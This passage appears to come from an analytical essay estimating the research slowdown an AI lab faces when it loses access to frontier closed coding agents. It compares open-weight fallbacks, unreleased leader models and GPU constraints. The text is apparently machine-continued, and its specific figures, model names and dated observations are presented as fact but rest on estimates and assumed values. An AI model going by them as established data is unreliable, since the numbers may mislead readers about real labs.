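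The last row may be plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers at Anthropic must already work several times as fast as before. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, but research speeds up only algorithmic progress. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, so tripling the pace would need nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times after allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration AI caused, then guesses about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

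Kwa's estimate in July was 2.5, and three or four months of model improvement doesn't obviously explain a fourfold difference. Kwa starts from code and assumes that agents help with nothing else, while Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling, a method that squares any error in that figure. If the true acceleration was 1.4, the result from all developers' models, Cotra's method would give a much smaller number.

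Anthropic's code output offers a check that depends less on invented values. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's formula converts these to labour speed-ups of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. If a lab's fallback in the second quarter had matched Anthropic's tools of two quarters earlier, its speed-up would have been 1.6 instead of 2.8, a loss of 44% of its labour speed and 25% of its research speed. If it had matched the tools of one quarter earlier, the losses would have been 15% and 8%.

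If long-winded code inflates every quarter's figure by the same proportion, it cancels out of the ratio. But during those months Anthropic's engineers were also learning to use agents and reorganising their work around them, and they probably wrote more barely useful code as code became easier to produce. A lab that fell back on an older agent would keep what its staff had learned, so 25% is probably somewhat too high for a six-month lag.

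A reasonable estimate is that a lab using agents about as heavily as Anthropic did in spring 2026 would lose 10% to 25% of its research speed, adding two to six months to an 18-month programme. The lag and Anthropic's code output have been measured, but the value of that code and how much compute matters have not. The estimate also assumes that being six months behind on benchmarks means being six months behind in a lab. If Cotra is right about autumn 2026, the loss for the most automated labs is already nearer 30%.

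### The leader, its customers and the refused lab

The best tool in use is better than any on sale. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September 2026, 47 days before Anthropic published them with the model's launch (METR, 2026). METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, then the best public Claude, on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's researchers could presumably use it at least that early. The head start is sometimes smaller. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models of the same date, dprkay estimates.

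This estimate assumes a head start of a month and a half, a six-month lag of open models behind public closed ones, and the same growth in extra speed as before.

| Lab | Months behind the leader | Length of task it can delegate | Labour speed-up | 18 months of the leader's research takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with unreleased models | 0 | 100% | 1.75 | 18.0 months |
| Rival buying public models | 1.5 | 75% | 1.60 | 18.8 months |
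| Lab on open weights | 7.5 | 24% | 1.25 | 21.3 months |

Being cut off moves a lab from the middle row to the bottom one, which adds two and a half months to its existing gap behind the leader. The total gap is relevant to whether the lab can still compete with Anthropic, but only the added months are relevant to how much it should spend on keeping its supplier.

The table probably understates the leader's advantage over the rival, because the leader runs its models at cost and can run as many as its chips allow. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing on their own models than ordinary customers do. That number seems to be rhetorical rather than measured, but the advantage is surely real.

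### What a lab can win back

If repeated attempts at tasks whose results a program can check cut the fallback's failure rate from one in five to one in eight, its *k* rises to 4 and the loss of research speed falls from 12% to 10%. The gain is small because extra attempts help mainly with tasks the lab was already delegating.

Adapting the model can help more, since it may let the agent do work it couldn't do before. GLM-5.3 improved greatly at post-training after learning from successful runs. But if 5% of the research staff spend their time adapting the agent, its labour speed-up has to rise from 1.25 to 1.32 to make up for their absence. A lab with thousands of staff would need a much smaller share of them for this, so large labs gain more from adaptation.

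Some labs will evade the ban, as engineers at several Chinese companies did. Someone who can use Claude on half their working days loses about half as much research speed as someone who can't use it at all. These labs risk sudden account closures, and they can't easily build shared tools on unauthorized accounts.

A lab that trains strong models of its own would also lose less research speed than the bottom row suggests, because its researchers can use each model before the weights are published. If Moonshot's researchers get each new Kimi a month and a half early, their lag behind public closed models falls from six months to four and a half, and their loss of research speed falls from 12% to about 9%.

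### Supervision and scarce chips

The starting values assume people spend as long supervising the fallback as they did supervising the closed agent. They may need longer, because a less reliable agent makes more mistakes that look like successes. If instructing and checking it takes two hours instead of one, *k* falls to about 2.2 and the loss of research speed rises from 12% to 13%. This estimate assumes people catch the errors. An unnoticed bug in a training run could waste weeks of computing, a much larger loss than the extra checking time.

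Judgement may be a bigger problem. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Closed agents are also weak at this, so a lab cut off from them loses little in this respect today. If they become good at it before open models do, the share of work that only closed agents can handle, which accounts for most of the lost research speed, would grow quickly.

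GPU supply could matter more than anything else for a small lab, because GPUs that serve an agent can't run experiments. If labour and compute contribute equally to research speed, a fallback that makes people 1.25 times as fast stops being worth running once it takes up 20% of the lab's GPUs, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. One copy of Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, so at that speedup a lab with 160 H100s would do research no faster with K3 than without AI. A lab with 10,000 H100s could run ten copies and lose less than 2% of its research speed from having fewer GPUs for experiments.

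The small lab can avoid this by running a smaller model, or by renting K3 from a host with the money it used to spend on closed agents. If no host will serve it and it can't buy more GPUs, it should probably save its chips for experiments and use the smallest model that its engineers find helpful.
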